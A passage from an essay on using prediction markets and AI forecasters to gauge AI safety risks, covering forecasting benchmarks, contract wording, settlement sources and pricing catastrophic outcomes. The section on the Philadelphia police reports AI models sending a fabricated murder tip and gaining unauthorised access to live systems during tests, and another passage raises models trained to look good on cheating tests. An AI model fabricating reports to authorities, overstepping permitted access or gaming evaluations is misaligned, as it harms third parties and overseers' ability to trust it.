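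Abaluck reanalysed the benchmark's public data in June 2026, partly to check that this improvement was real. No model took part for the whole period, so Abaluck compared two that overlapped for six rounds in 2025. GPT-4.1 was consistently about 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Abaluck used that gap to put the earlier and later results on one scale.

If we pick the best of many models after seeing the results, we will often pick one that was merely lucky. To avoid this, in each round Abaluck used the model that earlier rounds suggested would do best. The models chosen this way still beat the best ones from 2024 by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.013). They were about as accurate as the public's median forecast but remained less accurate than the superforecasters.

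A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Such specialised systems tend to do better than a language model on its own, which may explain part of the difference from Abaluck's result.

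Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound, and the institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

The most recent test of bots against active human forecasters was on Metaculus. Wilson (2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*) reported on 1 December that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

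### AI forecasters against market prices

Matching superforecasters isn't the same as beating a market. For the half of ForecastBench that comes from forecasting sites, entrants can see the site's price or forecast from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much they add to it. The benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score on the due date from the forecaster's:

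adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 questions that had settled, and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, on different questions.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested in August 2026, 442 were clearly worse than the market. That comparison is a little harsh on the entries, because it used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price in the instructions. But about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price. Only Cassi and the superforecasters seemed to beat the market, and among so many entries, two could appear to do so by luck.

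The benchmark's own test models did much better when given the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These were fairly basic models, and the best systems can search for information themselves, so the figures don't prove that every AI forecaster depends on markets. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), which comes from a company with a commercial interest in forecasting, uses another method and similarly finds that leading models added almost nothing to the price in 25 rounds of the benchmark.

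Betting results are more favourable to AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market price. It also reported that a developer of Preseen, another AI system, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Such an exceptional return is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader earns.

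### Do AI forecasters make markets unnecessary?

The main arguments for replacing markets with AI forecasters are lower cost and a wider choice of questions. Astral Codex Ten argues that markets cover only a small selection of popular questions and often have awkward rules, whereas an AI forecaster will answer almost any question immediately. A regulator could also ask the forecaster for its reasons, which a market price doesn't provide.

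The evidence on AI forecasters' accuracy is strongest for questions that also have a market or a long run of data. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their answers were already fairly clear. A question about whether a new model will help somebody attack a power grid may have no market price to copy and no past figures to extend, so a good average score is weak evidence of how well an AI forecaster would answer it.

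Lee and colleagues point out that markets also supply much of the material that developers use to build and test AI forecasters. If the markets closed, developers could still test their systems on official statistics and questions written for the purpose, but they would lose many questions that other people had already seriously tried to forecast.

A scored public record is necessary in either case, but it doesn't have to come from a market, since ForecastBench and Metaculus both publish scores. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, warns that an organiser could produce propaganda by writing leading questions and choosing sympathetic forecasters. Outsiders who distrust a market's price can bet against it, whereas they can only complain about an answer from a panel or an AI system. The essay's writer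 imagines putting $1 million of liquidity into each of 100 questions about AI, but doubts that this would be the most efficient use of the money.

AI forecasters could make smaller markets worthwhile. Carol needed a large market to justify a week of research, but an AI system might do similar reading for a few dollars, so it could profit from correcting a price with much less money at stake. A sponsor could then spread its subsidies over many more questions.

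More AI traders would not necessarily add independent judgement, however. In Wilson's results, the ten best bots together were almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind. Many bots use the same few language models, so they may make the same mistakes. Top AI forecasters, like the best humans, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. If those AI forecasters had supplied most of the money in a market on that question, its price would probably have been close to 5 cents.

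## How can a question about AI safety be settled?

Traders in Kalshi's Millennium Prize contract were forecasting what the Clay institute would do rather than what AI could do. Anyone who writes a contract on AI safety risks a similar mismatch. Most people want to know roughly "Will AI be safe?", but nobody can trade that question because nothing that happens would settle it. Two traders may agree on every fact and still disagree about who won. Suppose Ann bets that AI will prove unsafe next year, Ben bets that it will prove safe, and the year passes without a disaster. When Ben asks for his money, Ann replies that the world was lucky and points to an AI model that broke into a company's computers during a test.

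### From a worry to a contract

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh set out four tests for a contract. People must be able to check the outcome. The data behind it must keep appearing, measured the same way, until the contract ends. Traders must not be able to change the outcome cheaply, and enough people must want to trade. Their example of a bad contract is whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030. People could look up the sales but couldn't observe what they would have been without AI. Someone with a few million dollars could also distort a single product's sales, and hardly anyone would want to trade the contract.

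"Will AI be safe?" passes only the last test. To get from there to something an exchange could settle, Abaluck lists five components that every forecast must fix. The example is the GPT-7 question, and the right-hand column shows what traders could still argue about:

| Component | Abaluck's example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Whether some of the safeguards would be enough |
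| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | Whose death count to use |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | Whether investigators must have finished by then |
| Place | Anywhere in the world | What to do about countries with poor records |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially | What "substantially" means |

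Abaluck gives three examples of safeguards: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk requests, and giving different users different levels of access. If OpenAI adopted only two of them, traders could disagree about whether the condition had been met.

An AI model's causal role is harder to settle. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh avoid the problem by asking only whether a published number passes a threshold, whatever the reason. Abaluck can't, because a regulator is supposed to use the forecast to judge how dangerous one company's model is. It is at least easier to establish the cause of a single event than of a national trend. If an AI agent breaks into a server, the logs may show every command. But a terrorist who consulted GPT-7, three textbooks and a former colleague might have succeeded without GPT-7. The payout would then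 depend on the meaning of "substantially", and much of the evidence would probably be in OpenAI's own records.

Abaluck would use the same template for smaller events, such as security incidents, because they happen often enough to test the forecasters. Here is how "Will AI be safe?" might become a contract on one of them:

- "Will an AI system break into another organisation's computers in 2027?" This names an event, a period and, by default, the whole world. But it would also count a criminal who used AI as a tool.
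- Adding "without a person having told it to" excludes the criminal. A harmless intrusion would still count as much as one that shut a hospital.
- Adding "and cost the organisation at least $1 million" sets the severity. Somebody still has to establish the facts.
- Adding "according to a report that a national government agency publishes by 30 June 2028" says who does so, and gives them six months after the year ends.

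An exchange could list the last version, which has no condition because it covers every AI system. But that version leaves out much of the original worry. A reader who saw a price of 10 cents would learn nothing about biological weapons, or about break-ins that no agency investigates. A sponsor who wanted a picture of AI safety would need a set of such contracts and would have to find traders for each.

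### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real, unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The tip went to spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The public learned of it on 9 October from the police and from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

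Whether this was an AI safety incident depends on the wording of the contract. The tip would count under a contract on AI systems giving false information to public bodies, but not under one on unauthorised access, because the police found no sign of any. A contract on disobedience would probably exclude it too, because Anthropic's instructions had not forbidden the model to fill in and send forms, though they had forbidden it to buy anything, open an account, log in, give out personal details or send anything destructive.

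A contract on deception would be harder to settle. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but might change its mind after further analysis. If it did so after an exchange had paid the traders, the exchange would have difficulty recovering the money.

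People also disagreed about how serious the incidents were. Anthropic said the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. The police said their safeguards had limited the effect of the tip but did not make it less serious. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that called several of Anthropic's cases "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". If a contract had used only the term "serious incident", the exchange would have had to choose among these descriptions.

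If the contract had ended on 31 August, it would have closed four weeks before Anthropic learned about the tip, but after two other disclosures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. It found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

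Judged on these cases alone, a YES contract would have paid as follows:

| What had to happen by 31 August | Date of settlement | YES pays | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model gives a police force false information | 1 September | $0 | Nobody had discovered the tip |
| An AI model gives a police force false information | 31 December | $1 | The model sent the tip in July |
| A company reports that its AI model acted on an outside system without authorisation | 1 September | $1 | Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July |
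| A government body reports that an AI model acted online without authorisation | 1 September | $1 | The UK institute's report of 4 August |
| A government body reports that an AI model's unauthorised action caused real-world harm | 1 September | $0 | The UK institute found no such harm |

The first two contracts describe the same event and pay opposite amounts. A contract therefore needs one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. In Philadelphia, 83 days passed between the tip and its publication, so six months for evidence would have been enough. However, a later deadline ties up traders' money for longer.

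A later deadline helps only if someone is looking for incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, the earliest from April, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in, from January. An exchange settling a contract on whether a Claude model had broken into an outside system in the first quarter of 2026 would have settled it as NO in early August, but as YES after the new report on 9 September.

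Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This makes its count more believable, but few companies will search as thoroughly. A company that never checked its records would have no incidents to report, and traders who expected this would keep the price of its incident contract low. Readers could easily mistake that low price for evidence of safety.

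### Who supplies the answer?

Exchanges could settle AI safety contracts from several sources, which measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | How a company could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | Totals such as jobs or deaths, whatever the cause | Hardly at all, if the total is large |
| Incident databases | Events that became public and that editors included | Keep events quiet, or dispute the editors' description |
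| Legally required reports | Events that the law covers and somebody has noticed | Search less, or class an event as minor |
| Independent test series | How models behave in set tasks | Train a model for the tests |
| Votes on AI answers | Which answers users prefer | Make answers more pleasing |
| Votes on the outcome | What the voters declare | Buy votes, where they are for sale |
| A named judge | One person's reading of the rules | Lobby the judge |

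Official statistics are the hardest to manipulate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly estimates of employment and wages for about 830 occupations, which is why Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh want to use them. There are no comparable statistics on harm from AI. A contract on total losses from fraud would be easy to settle, but losses might rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

Incident databases record AI as the cause, but their editors rely heavily on news reports. No database could have included the Philadelphia tip by 31 August, because the police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them where to look.

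The law could force companies to disclose more. On the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents. That wouldn't be enough to settle a contract, because a company can notify a victim without telling the public. European law also has gaps. Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* says that the EU's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, and that some duties also apply to models that pose a systemic risk. A model outside both groups isn't automatically covered, so the delay in Philadelphia might not have broken EU law.

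An independent test can settle a question without anyone having to wait for an accident. Suppose a testing firm publishes, every few months, how often each leading AI agent cheats in a set of test scenarios. A contract on next spring's figure would settle quickly, and an exchange could list dozens of such contracts, which would be enough to check whether the prices were accurate. But a company could train its model to behave well in those scenarios without making it more honest elsewhere. The firm might also change the scenarios, so a contract would need to name a fixed version of the test.

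A poor measure can still attract plenty of traders. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI use the ranking on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In Asterisk, Dan Schwarz objects that Arena counts votes instead of scoring models on objective tasks, and that AI experts do not consider it a credible measure. He adds that a week is too short to help anyone make a decision. The contracts do well on at least two of the four tests, since anyone can read the ranking and people like betting on it. Schwarz's objection is a reason to add a fifth test, that the number should measure something worth knowing. The problem is worse for safety, because users may prefer a model that helps with everything to one that refuses dangerous requests.

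### Deaths on Manifold

On Manifold, the person who opens a market normally decides its outcome. One user opened separate markets on whether an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people before 2029. Deaths counted only if the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and not if it was following orders from an authorised person. Deaths from an air strike that an officer had ordered an AI system to carry out would therefore probably not count.

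These rules leave a lot to the judge's discretion. Someone asked the creator of a set of Manifold markets on AI deaths whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus. The creator hadn't decided. An obvious blunder by the laboratory's staff or a poor safety record at the laboratory would count against blaming the AI, while evidence that the AI's work had made the virus more infectious would count in favour. These are sensible ways to assign blame, but anyone who bought a contract was betting partly on the creator's future opinion.

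Metaculus has used a stricter rule in two questions on AI disasters. They exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor an AI system properly. Most real accidents involve some negligence. Anthropic described its instructions in the Philadelphia test as imprecise and took 72 days to notice the result. If a similar mistake killed people, the question could resolve No because the company had been careless.

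The prices in the Manifold series were also inconsistent. At one point traders gave a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56% chance of at least 10,000, which is impossible, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. On a real-money exchange, someone could have bought YES on the lower toll for 55 cents and NO on the higher toll for 44 cents, a total of 99 cents:

- with fewer than 1,000 deaths, only the NO contract pays, so the trader collects $1
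- with 1,000 to 9,999 deaths, both pay, so the trader collects $2
- with 10,000 or more, only the YES contract pays, so the trader collects $1

The trader can't lose, but the guaranteed profit is one cent, perhaps after years of waiting. There were also few traders to take it. Both markets had fewer than 15, and even the busiest in the series, the one on 100,000 deaths, had 28.

Two prices can seem inconsistent when the markets simply have different rules. Another Manifold market gave a 32% chance to an AI disaster before 2030 that caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. This was higher than the price for 100,000 deaths before 2029, but the 32% market covered an extra year, counted disasters that met only the damage threshold, and included people misusing AI. A newspaper that printed the two numbers side by side without the rules would mislead its readers.

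A question that measures damage in dollars also needs rules about which losses count. Some Manifold questions exclude falls in share prices, but one on $1 trillion of damage before 2070 did not mention them. A reader pointed out that the sudden popularity of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had cut the market value of technology companies by about that amount, without causing the kind of harm the question was presumably about.

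### When money depends on one person's report

When traders keep challenging a proposed outcome on Polymarket, the dispute goes to a vote among people who own UMA's digital tokens. Those with more tokens have more votes. Voters in the minority can lose some of their tokens, so each has a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose. In March 2025 the voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries did not sign one until the end of April. Polymarket acknowledged that its users had expected a different result, but refused to give refunds. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake might be able to afford enough tokens to influence a vote on its safety record.

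Traders can also pressure whoever reports the facts. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck Israel on 10 March. Many Polymarket users had bet against a strike that day. An intercepted missile would not have counted as a strike, so they demanded that Fabian change the story to say that only fragments of one had landed. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* describes how users shared a doctored screenshot in which Fabian seemed to back down. One bettor, who had staked $900,000, threatened to kill Fabian and claimed to know where the journalist's family was.

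Kalshi decides outcomes itself instead of holding votes, but a correct forecast can still pay nothing. Traders had bet $54 million on when Ali Khamenei would be removed from power. After air strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, Kalshi said it did not allow bets on death, cancelled the wagers and refunded them. Anyone who writes a contract on deaths caused by AI would need to deal with such exclusions before trading begins.

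In an AI safety market, the person in Fabian's position might be a police press officer, an editor of an incident database or a tester at a government institute. Requiring two independent reports before YES pays would protect against one false report, but people who had bet on NO could then cheat by silencing just one of the two sources. With three sources and a majority rule, they would have to influence two. Limiting each trader to a small stake would also reduce the temptation to cheat. But PredictIt's $850 limit probably made its election prices less accurate, so a sponsor may have to accept a worse forecast to protect the people who report the facts.

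## Can a market price a catastrophe that traders may not survive?

A contract on an AI catastrophe can trade at a misleading price even if its wording is clear and its judge is honest. The disaster might kill the people who bet on it. It might be many years away, and traders can earn interest elsewhere in the meantime. Because nothing like it has happened before, nobody can tell from experience whose estimate to trust.

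### Nobody left to collect

Suppose there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster next year, and four out of five such disasters would leave nobody to collect a bet. There are three possibilities:

- 95%: no disaster happens, and NO pays $1
- 1%: a disaster happens that people survive, and YES pays $1
- 4%: a disaster happens and nobody collects anything

Ann knows all this and cares only about money she can spend. Any money she doesn't bet stays in a savings account, where it would be just as useless to her in the last case. She therefore ignores that case and considers only the other 96%. A YES contract is worth $0.01 / 0.96 to her, or about 1 cent. Ben makes the same calculation before buying NO, so the price settles near 1 cent even though both believe the chance of disaster is 5%.

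The price would barely rise if the danger became much worse. If the chance of the unsurvivable disaster rose from 4% to 50%, a YES contract would be worth 0.01 / 0.50, or 2 cents. A newspaper could then report a 2% risk when every trader put it at 51%.

Using play money doesn't remove the incentive to bet against extinction. A comment under *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes people who make that bet for "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". Someone who wanted to warn the public could buy YES at a loss, but other traders would have a reason to keep selling to them until the price fell back.

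### Money tied up for ten years

Suppose a disaster that everyone would survive has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years, and savers can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in ten years is worth 1 / 1.04¹⁰ today, or about 68 cents. A YES contract has a 1% chance of paying that dollar, so buyers will pay at most 0.7 cents for it. A NO contract has a 99% chance of paying it and is worth about 67 cents. Selling YES at 33 cents amounts to buying NO at 67 cents, so sellers need at least 33 cents.

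At any price between 0.7 and 33 cents, people who know the true chance will neither buy nor sell. If one worried person offers to buy at 20 cents, that offer could stay open for years. A trader might sell at 20 cents hoping the price will soon fall, but that is a bet more on other traders' opinions than on the disaster.

An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest. Suppose it invests the dollar behind each pair of contracts and gives the winner the interest as well:

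| Yearly interest from the exchange | Most a buyer would pay for YES | Least a seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 cents | 33 cents |
| 2% | 0.8 cents | 18 cents |
| 3% | 0.9 cents | 10 cents |
| 4% | 1 cent | 1 cent |

The gap disappears only if the exchange pays traders as much as they could earn elsewhere. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket began doing so on some long-running markets in 2025. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* mentions a 4% rate on a market about the 2028 presidential election. But a trader in a ten-year contract needs that interest for all ten years, and an exchange may cut the rate. Interest also gives traders no reason to bet on a disaster they expect to kill them.

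### No feedback on who is right

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should not base policy on any published probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen many small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who forecast extinction from AI are guessing, because they have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory. The guesses vary widely as a result. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

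Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Two forecasters answer many questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so turns a one-in-a-million risk into 1%. This mistake barely affects the second forecaster's score. On a question with a true chance *p* below 1%, it adds (0.01 − *p*)² to the expected Brier score, an average of about 0.00003, and only one question in a hundred has a chance that low. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a trillion forecasts from each person to be 95% sure that the better one came out ahead, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

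Those numbers are so large partly because the two people in the example answer different questions, and one of them may get easier ones. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of these would have a true chance below 1%, so about 1,000 questions could be enough for a tournament that asked only about rare events. But a good record on 1,000 floods and bank failures would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

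Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A logarithmic score also discourages very low estimates, because anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would increase the risk, as they also claim. Their essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't show that the risk is small. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more practical case for forecasting in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that even modest improvements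 in forecasts of the next one to five years could save many lives.

A prediction market is biased toward underestimating the risk of extinction. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that people who overestimate this risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. After twenty quiet years, most of the money would belong to traders who had always bet against a disaster. This would be true whether the yearly risk had been one in a million or 1%, and even at 1% there is an 82% chance of twenty years without a disaster.

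### Paying the pessimist first

The simplest remedy is to pay the person who expects the disaster in advance. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes such a bet with Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, which settles most arguments about the outcome.

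Caplan regards his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that interest rates, after inflation, will stay below 5.5% a year, since $100 invested at 5.5% would double in 13 years. Someone who instead borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation would owe $147 in 2030, adjusted for inflation, rather than the $200 owed under the bet. Under either arrangement, they would owe nothing if the world had ended. A pessimist with good credit should therefore prefer the bank loan, however likely they think the end is. If many people traded such bets, the price would mostly measure the cost of borrowing.

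The price would also reflect trust, because Caplan has to believe that Yudkowsky will pay. An exchange would demand a deposit to guarantee payment, but a pessimist who must lock up $200 to receive $100 has less money to spend before the catastrophe, which defeats the purpose of the bet.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports giving $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives to the same date. Doubling the money in under four years is a return of at least 19% a year, compared with 5.5% for the earlier bet. The return is higher because Colbourn accepted Yudkowsky's terms with less time left, so it doesn't show that the risk has more than tripled. People also make these bets to show that they are sincere, and may accept poor terms for the publicity.

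Caplan also reports never having met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years before extinction. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it sounds, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% still sees an 80% chance of having to repay the loan.

### Do interest rates already contain the answer?

If a bet on the end of the world is really a loan, the enormous market in government bonds might already contain a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that it does. Their starting point is a standard equation in economics:

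*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, and *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead. *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* measures how much people want to keep their spending steady. People who expect to die soon or to be very rich have little reason to save, so either belief reduces the supply of loans and pushes interest rates up.

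The effect should be large. With *σ* = 1 and *ρ* = 1%, an economy growing by 2% a year has an interest rate of 3%. If investors became certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity within 30 years, or the bond market was badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of their work, uses inflation forecasts from 89 countries to add evidence that higher expected growth raises long-term rates.

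Bonds avoid the worst of the payout problem, because an investor who bets that rates will rise makes money as soon as other investors become worried, which may be years before any disaster. But this works only if there is a warning. The blog Strange Loop Canon reviews several ways to bet on AI doom and concludes that someone who expects it to arrive suddenly, with nobody else convinced beforehand, has almost nothing to bet on.

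The more serious objection is that nobody can tell from an interest rate whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction, and a government would want to know which. In the equation above, with *σ* = 1, an extra percentage point of either annual growth or annual extinction risk would raise the rate by one point.

Interest rates may not even rise as predicted. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest version of the theory, this would mean that the average release lowered either investors' expected annual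 growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome could be extinction, or a world so rich that nobody needs savings.

It would be odd if news of faster AI progress had reassured investors about extinction, and there are other explanations for a fall in interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this could happen if AI makes the owners of risky assets richer while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions the pessimistic reading. AI might improve the government's finances, which would make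 its bonds safer and let it borrow more cheaply.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that interest rates fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This suggests that investors respond to AI news, but nobody has yet worked out how to turn that response into a probability of catastrophe.

### Catastrophe bonds

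The kind of catastrophe bond that AI Frontiers suggested for AI developers is easier to interpret because its terms specify the disaster. It pays regular interest, which largely compensates investors for tying up their money for ten years. Investors pay at the start, so the money for victims is already available if the disaster happens.

The payout problem remains. In the earlier example, the chance of disaster was 5%. If a safe investment paid 4% and investors expected to survive every disaster, the bond would have to pay about 9.5% to match the safe investment on average. But four out of five of these disasters would make the safe investment worthless too, so investors would accept about 5.1%. The interest above 4% would measure the risk of disasters that financial markets survive, plus whatever investors charge for taking a risk they don't understand.

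Strange Loop Canon imagines a bank dividing such a bond into three layers, covering misuse of AI, biological disasters and the collapse of society. Prices for the first two layers would be informative, but a price for the third would be close to meaningless, because if society collapsed, money would matter little to either the investors who lost it or the people it was owed to.

### Tickets to a shelter

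Robin Hanson proposes trading something that people would want during the disaster itself. *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggests tickets for a place in an underground shelter on a particular future date. A place in a shelter is also worth something in quiet times, so *Compare Refuge, Resort*, another post on the blog, pairs each shelter with a nearby resort that is about as comfortable but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets that people will trade for one shelter ticket measures the danger. Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could support 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

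Suppose a week at the resort costs $100. Buyers think there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that week and that the shelter would raise their chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points, and they value survival at $1 million. They will pay an extra 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500 for the shelter, so a shelter ticket costs $600, six times as much as a resort ticket. If the chance of disaster doubled, a shelter ticket would cost $1,100, or eleven times as much.

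The ratio would also change if people lost confidence in the shelter or became richer and valued their lives more highly. One reader of Hanson's blog objected that the tickets depend on "the world ending plus a lot of other stuff", and another expected powerful people to confiscate them. Hanson replied that prices would still be useful if there were a substantial chance that the shelters would honour the tickets.

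A mine full of food offers good protection against a pandemic, even one that somebody designed with AI, but much less against a hostile AI system that searched for survivors. If people expected such a system, a shelter ticket would be worth little. Ticket prices could therefore stay low either because traders thought AI was harmless or because they thought hiding was hopeless.

### Near misses and smaller disasters

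Armstrong suggests trading contracts on events that people survive and that happen repeatedly, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, or accidents in biotechnology laboratories. Traders who underestimate the risk would then lose money often enough to learn from it. For AI, the equivalents would be contracts on unauthorised break-ins or attacks that cause a specified amount of damage.

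These contracts avoid the payout problem, and most could settle within a year. Their prices would measure the chance of the smaller events, and someone would then have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from them. Suppose AI incidents costing at least $1 million happen 100 times a year, and those costing at least $10 million happen 10 times a year. If the number keeps falling tenfold each time the damage rises tenfold, a $1 trillion disaster should happen about once in 10,000 years. If the larger incidents happen 20 times a year instead, and the number keeps falling fivefold for each tenfold rise in damage, such a disaster should happen about once in 156 years.

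Astronomers can make this kind of calculation for asteroids because physics connects small impacts with large ones. Nobody knows of a similar rule for AI. A near miss may even reduce the danger by frightening companies into improving their security. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* also warns that defending against one expected threat may lead attackers to choose another.

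Contracts on smaller disasters can still help people prepare. The same essay suggests that a donor could promise $100 million for emergency work if AI-assisted hackers cause more than $1 billion in damage. The donor would release the money in stages as a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% and 75%, so the response could begin before the attack. This requires an accurate price for the cyberattack contract but no estimate of the chance of extinction.

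### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

The remaining remedies don't depend on the event's outcome. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides good forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and report what they find, your best strategy is to do the same.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment in which 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for being close to the real outcome. Another could win prizes for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate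 and both beat the third, with median scores of −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 on a standardized measure of error where lower is better. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

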